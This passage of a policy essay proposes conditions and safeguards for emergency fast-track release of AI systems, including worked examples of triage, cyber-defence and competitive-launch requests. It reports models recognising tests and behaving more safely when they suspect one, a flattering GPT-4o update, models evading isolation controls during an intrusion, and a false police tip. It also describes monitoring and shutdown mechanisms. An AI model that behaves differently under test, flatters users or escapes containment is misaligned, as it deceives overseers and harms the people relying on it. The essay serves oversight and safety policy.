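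Organisations could start by ranking flaws by urgency. The executive order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that checks reported flaws and decides which patches should come first. Organisations can then install the urgent patches on a few machines before the rest and keep the old version ready to restore. This keeps the rule's *D* short and limits how many people a bad patch can harm. It is harder with old systems that were not designed for frequent updates, a problem Geller (2026) raises in *'What the hell is going on?'*. A hospital could install an urgent patch on one ward's computers in the morning and on the others that evening, as long as the nurses on the first ward can still work out their points score on paper.

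## What criteria and safeguards should a fast track for AI have?

Most of the evidence on emergency permissions comes from drugs, vaccines and medical tests. AI systems differ from these products, so a fast track for AI can copy only part of the medical procedure.

### How far the medical comparison holds

Daniel Carpenter's research linked FDA deadlines to later safety problems. In 2024, he and Carson Ezell examined the idea of an "FDA for AI". Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites them, urges governments to seriously consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, but lists steps that would have to come first. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher expect US courts to accept such a requirement, but say that Congress would have to pass a law first and that an agency's ordinary procedures may be too slow for AI. Until the US has an ordinary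 standard for frontier models, a fast track for them can only be voluntary or a condition of government AI purchases.

Unlike a drug's chemistry, an AI system can change after approval through updates, retraining, new kinds of data or adjustments by a hospital, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out.

In the EU and the UK, a drug company can make minor changes to a product after notifying the regulator, but needs approval for major ones that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests a similar procedure for major changes to foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build. But AI changes much more often than drugs do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes updates to models' weights as nearly weekly, and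 treats this as a reason to regulate companies instead of individual models. It is also hard to tell beforehand which changes are minor. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users had passed OpenAI's standard tests. Because fast-track permission lasts only a few months, a fast track can avoid most of this difficulty by allowing no changes to the system except urgent security fixes.

Software also spreads faster than medicine. The first COVID-19 vaccine doses were scarce, so officials could monitor the first recipients before most people were vaccinated. A developer can release a model to hundreds of millions of people within days, and they can use it for purposes nobody tested. Because manufacturing doesn't slow the release of AI as it does for drugs, a fast-track approval has to limit how many people can use the system at first.

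The biggest difference is that some AI models can recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites British government figures showing that, when testers asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the newer model mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted less often (2.3% compared with 11.0%), so anyone who read only the unprompted comments would have thought the problem was shrinking.

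Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *SayDo* (2026), which tests how safely models control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. At these rates, if the model always suspected a test in the laboratory and never in real use, laboratory testing would understate its rate of unsafe actions by more than a third. But the evidence is mixed, because *SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one run the model reasoned that the correct response to a test might be to refuse, but then carried out the instruction.

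More realistic tests make it less likely that a model will recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested at most 2.6 times as often in simulations of ordinary use as in real use. The gap was generally much larger in traditional tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes limiting safety claims to those that hold even when a model behaves differently when tested. On a fast track, a frontier model's good behaviour in tests should therefore count for little by itself. The developer would have to rely more on protections that work even if the model behaves badly, such as running it on isolated computers and allowing only a few people to use it. The medical comparison fits the hospital's deterioration model much better because that model can't recognise a test.

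### Five conditions for entry

The following conditions are a proposal, and none of the existing exceptions for medicine or AI combines them all. A developer should get emergency permission only if:

1. An official who gains nothing from the release has declared a specific emergency.
2. No tested alternative is good enough, including an older model.
3. The developer has supplied a minimum of evidence that nobody can waive.
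4. The system is likely to bring its benefit before the emergency ends.
5. People can see the system fail and can stop it.

A request should have to meet every condition, because a large benefit doesn't make a system easier to stop. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a similar rule for AI certificates. An assessor would score a system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and record-keeping, and a low score on any of them would normally block it. The rule is sensible, but scoring alignment from 0 to 100, as Saparning proposes, suggests a precision that nobody can achieve while models can tell when they are being tested. Officials could more honestly record whether the developer has met each condition and give their reasons.

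An emergency declaration should name the harm, the people at risk and the event that will end the emergency. It could cite an outbreak of a specific disease in a specific region, but "competition in AI" is too general to qualify. Developers and their investors gain from a release, and a ministry that has promised to use the system may gain too. The official who declares the emergency should therefore not work for the agency that wants the system, and a separate body should judge the evidence.

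Alternatives to the new system should include any tested option, even if no regulator has approved it. For software, the best alternative is often the developer's previous model, which customers can usually keep using at no extra risk. The developer should compare the two on the same cases. If even a two-day comparison is impossible, the developer should have to explain why.

The minimum evidence required would depend on the system. A narrow tool should run silently on the people it is meant to serve until it has covered a set number of cases. For a frontier model, the developer should test whether it can help cause a catastrophe, whether outsiders can break its safeguards and whether it can escape the computers that contain it. The developer must also give a credible upper limit on irreversible harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous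 capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A clean test result therefore doesn't establish the upper limit on harm unless the developer can show that the test would have found the danger.

Nobody should have the power to waive this minimum, because officials with that power would face the most pressure to use it in the worst emergencies. Developers could not reasonably call the minimum excessive in principle. OpenAI itself wrote in September 2026 that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, well before anyone outside the company uses the model.

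The benefit must also arrive in time. If hospitals need ten weeks to install a tool and train staff, and officials expect the outbreak to last eight, the tool should take the ordinary route. The developer's estimate should include every step between release and benefit. For a tool that finds software flaws, that includes the time needed to fix them.

### What can be stopped, and how fast

Publishing a model's weights fails the fifth condition, because the developer can't recall the copies if a stop condition is met. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, but it accepts that people can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power.

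Open weights can be useful in an emergency because a hospital that has a poor internet connection, or isn't allowed to send patient records elsewhere, might need its own copy of a model. But a developer can install a copy on the hospital's computers under a contract without publishing the weights. The condition also allows the hospital to download an older model that is already public, because the hospital can switch off its own copy. It only prevents a developer from using an emergency to publish new weights sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for worst-case misuse before such a release, including deliberate retraining for harm, and an outbreak doesn't make that test less necessary.

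Developers should not use the fast track to release a medical tool openly, even if it looks harmless. Publishing it probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a developer who later found a fault would not know which clinics were still using the old version.

A developer can stop a model much faster if it runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks AI jobs on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Output also stops if Control Room fails. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that jobs need permission for each request to the model and that stored permissions cause the delay, which OpenAI wants to eliminate. The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public services.

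Halting a bad system usually takes less time than noticing the problem or deciding what to do. OpenAI halts a process that its monitoring has flagged if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and a faster way to halt the model would have made no difference. When a developer on a fast track tests its monitoring with planted faults, it should therefore also time the decision and the halt. Halting a model also doesn't retrieve a file it has stolen or cancel a message it has sent, so a model that can take such actions needs tighter limits from the start.

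### Safeguards after permission

| Safeguard | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Narrow use | The permission names the version, the users, the places and the task |
| Continued testing | The developer completes every postponed test on a published schedule |
| Reporting | Serious harm within 24 hours, and results every week |
| Stop conditions | Officials set the numbers before release, and the system stops by default if it crosses them |
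| Expiry | The permission ends after 90 days, with one renewal if the developer supplies the evidence it promised |
| Publication | Officials publish the decision, the reasons and the missing evidence on the day it takes effect |
| Liability | One named party compensates people the system harms |

The periods are judgements, but some have precedents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that California gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a deadline of two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code also states that a report is not an admission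 of wrongdoing. A fast track should include the same provision, because a company that fears blame may delay reporting.

Deadlines for incidents take effect only once somebody notices one, so a fast track would also require weekly results, even if nothing seemed to have gone wrong. These would include the number of people affected, the errors found and the progress of the remaining tests.

Stop conditions need numerical thresholds because people who have worked hard to introduce a system are poorly placed to judge when it has failed. Stopping by default, as OpenAI does after 30 minutes, also prevents a slow or divided committee from keeping a faulty system running. However, false alarms will interrupt some good systems. Hospitals can accept these interruptions if nurses still know how to use their points score, but a tool that nobody can work without should not be on a fast track, because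 interrupting it would be dangerous.

Saparning's certificates would make expiry easier to enforce. Each would state the permitted use, the conditions and the end date in a form that software can read, so a hospital's computers could check that the permission was still valid. The computers should warn staff well before the end date, so that a model doesn't become unavailable without notice during a night shift.

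The developer should normally be liable, because it knows most about the system and chose to apply. It could recover money from a hospital that used the tool outside the permission, but an injured patient shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault. Because a small company may go bankrupt, as Cue Health did, the developer should also have to provide insurance or a deposit. Some companies will refuse to apply on these terms. If the government wants their products badly enough, it can openly take over part of the liability, but patients should still receive compensation.

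### Three requests

The three requests below are invented. In the first, a health ministry has declared an outbreak, and a company wants to supply the deterioration model to 20 hospitals as a triage tool. Together, the hospitals admit 1,000 patients with the disease each week, of whom 200 get worse. The company had planned an eight-week silent trial at one hospital and asks to skip it.

That trial would have covered about 80 patients who got worse. If all 20 hospitals ran the model silently, they would cover 400 in two weeks. The officials should therefore reject the request to skip the trial but offer the shorter one. Nurses would keep using the points score, and the hospitals would record what each method predicted for every patient.

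If the model did better than the score, ten hospitals chosen at random could turn on its alerts while the other ten ran it silently for eight more weeks. The second group would provide a fair comparison. It would also give a more accurate count of the model's misses, because no alerts would change those patients' care.

Suppose the points score catches 70% of patients who get worse, a good model 80% and a bad one 60%. The waiting hospitals see about 100 such patients a week, and the officials decide in advance to stop the model if it catches fewer than 70 of them. Each weekly check would stop a bad model about 98% of the time and a good one less than 1% of the time. Over eight checks, the chance of wrongly stopping a good model would be about 5%, which seems acceptable given how quickly the checks would detect a bad one.

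In the second request, attackers are breaking into water companies through flaws in their control software. The national cybersecurity agency declares an emergency, and a developer offers a new model to 30 organisations that maintain or run the software. The developer hasn't finished testing how the model behaves on live systems.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give cyber defenders an advantage before attackers get the same abilities. This is a good reason to prepare defenders early, although OpenAI also has a commercial interest in supplying them. Unlike the attacks on the water companies, the window would not meet the first condition by itself, because it isn't tied to a particular attack and nobody could say when it had closed.

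It is harder to judge whether the defenders need this model. Suppose a public model already finds 200 real flaws a week and the maintainers can fix 50. A new model that finds 400 would help only if it was also better at writing patches or at picking out the flaws that attackers are using. A two-day comparison could measure both. If the new model did no better at either task, the officials should refuse the request and send the maintainers more engineers.

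If the model did better, the organisations that maintain the software could use it on isolated copies of their code. They would need evidence that the isolation works, since OpenAI's models got around such controls when they broke into Hugging Face. The developer should run the model on its own computers so that it can close an account at once. Each organisation should see only the flaws in its own software, because nobody can take back a leaked list. Organisations that only run the software would wait for the patches.

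In the third request, a company has six weeks of tests left on a general-purpose model. It hears that a rival will launch next week and asks to release its own model first. The officials should refuse, because nobody outside the company faces an emergency, customers can keep using the company's current model, and the company would gain most from an earlier launch.

Companies do postpone launches, though this one might say it can't wait. WDBO's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed a model in September because its researchers had raised concerns. If the rival's model proved dangerous and the company's own model could help people defend themselves, the company could make a new fast-track request for those defenders. The company would have to meet the same conditions as the developer in the water case, and the general public would still wait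 for the tests.

| Condition | Triage tool | Cyber model | Launch before a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific emergency | Yes | Yes | No |
| No good tested alternative | The silent trial will tell | A two-day comparison will tell | No, the current model works |
| Minimum evidence | After two weeks | Only for isolated copies, once tested | No |
| Benefit in time | Yes | Only if it speeds up fixes | None for an emergency |
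| Can be seen and stopped | Yes | Access can, leaked findings can't | Only partly |
| Decision | Ten hospitals first, after the trial | Maintainers only | Refuse |

### Are the conditions too slow?

Sherkow quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Adler's view that government regulation inevitably slows the development and adoption of new technology, but notes that some such complaints rest on data that are missing or hard to find. For the triage tool, the harm from delay can at least be estimated. With the earlier figures (10 patients helped or 30 harmed a week, and two weeks to stop a bad model), a two-week silent trial that caught every bad model would be worth running unless the model had more than a 75% chance of working.

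A fast track that always requires a trial could sometimes deprive patients of help from a model that a hospital was right to trust. But the reviews of COVID-19 models found very few that had been properly tested, so confidence before a trial would usually be misplaced. Officials who could waive the trial for promising models would probably waive it for too many.

Some emergencies last only hours, so even a two-day comparison would take too long. An emergency service should be able to start using a system immediately if the system had already met the minimum evidence requirement and the service files its request within 24 hours. This exception should not cover untested systems.

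Governments can also declare emergencies too freely. Under this proposal, a declaration alone would not allow an AI system to be released, because an independent body would still have to judge the other four conditions. The declaration would have to name an event that could end, and it could lapse after 30 days unless the legislature extended it. A government that controls the legislature and chooses the independent body's members could still bypass these safeguards. Publishing a list of the missing evidence would at least show voters and courts what the government had decided to ignore.

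The COVID-19 tests and the European pesticide permits show how temporary permissions can last for years, with or without an expiry date. Under the proposal, officials would therefore specify the evidence required for renewal when they first grant permission, and could renew it only once. After 180 days, the developer would have to meet the ordinary standard or withdraw the system. At 1,000 admissions a week, the 20 hospitals would have admitted about 25,000 patients by then, so the company should have had enough time and cases to test its model.

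That limit would still be hard to enforce if hospitals had come to depend on the model. It would also remove some good systems, for instance when an outbreak ended before the developer had enough cases. Hospitals could keep running such a model silently, so they could learn from the next outbreak without making the emergency permission permanent.

### Preparing before the emergency

Many of these delays come from work that people could do in advance. *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues, June 2020) called for new ways to use AI safely and quickly in the pandemic. Their institute's summary, CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), explains that urgency doesn't justify neglecting oversight and risk assessment, and that people must instead find ways to do them just as urgently. *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*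 (Heaven, 2020) reports that for Whittlestone this means anticipating problems, building safety and reliability into AI systems, and involving technical experts at every level.

Before a new disease appears, hospitals can agree on how to share records, settle the legal terms, install software that runs models silently and practise with an ordinary illness such as flu. At Johns Hopkins, collecting the data took far longer than the silent trial. A group of 20 hospitals that had made these arrangements could begin a silent trial within days of receiving a model.

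Governments also have to prepare. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from a varied set of possible AI crises and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. In their pilot, they found that governments could rarely use the abilities they needed in time without specific preparation. This is weak evidence, because the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities and relied on its own judgement. In a result that bears directly on a fast track, the ability to contain an AI system already in use was decisive in 32% of the scenarios, more than any other ability rated, while the ability to mobilise institutions was decisive in only 4%.

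Preparing for only one kind of crisis is risky. Pandemic flu topped the UK's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. For AI, it makes more sense to prepare things that would help in many emergencies, such as independent testers with security clearance, agreed minimum evidence for each type of system, and the legal power to order a shutdown.

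Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues recommend also requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to specific protections that would apply if a model crosses a danger threshold.

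They address emergencies that AI causes, whereas a fast track is for emergencies that AI might relieve. The same officials should plan for both, because a system released hurriedly to deal with one emergency could cause another. Each year, the officials could test the plan by ordering a hospital to switch off an AI tool for one shift. They would time how long the order takes to reach the wards and check whether the nurses can still calculate a points score by hand.
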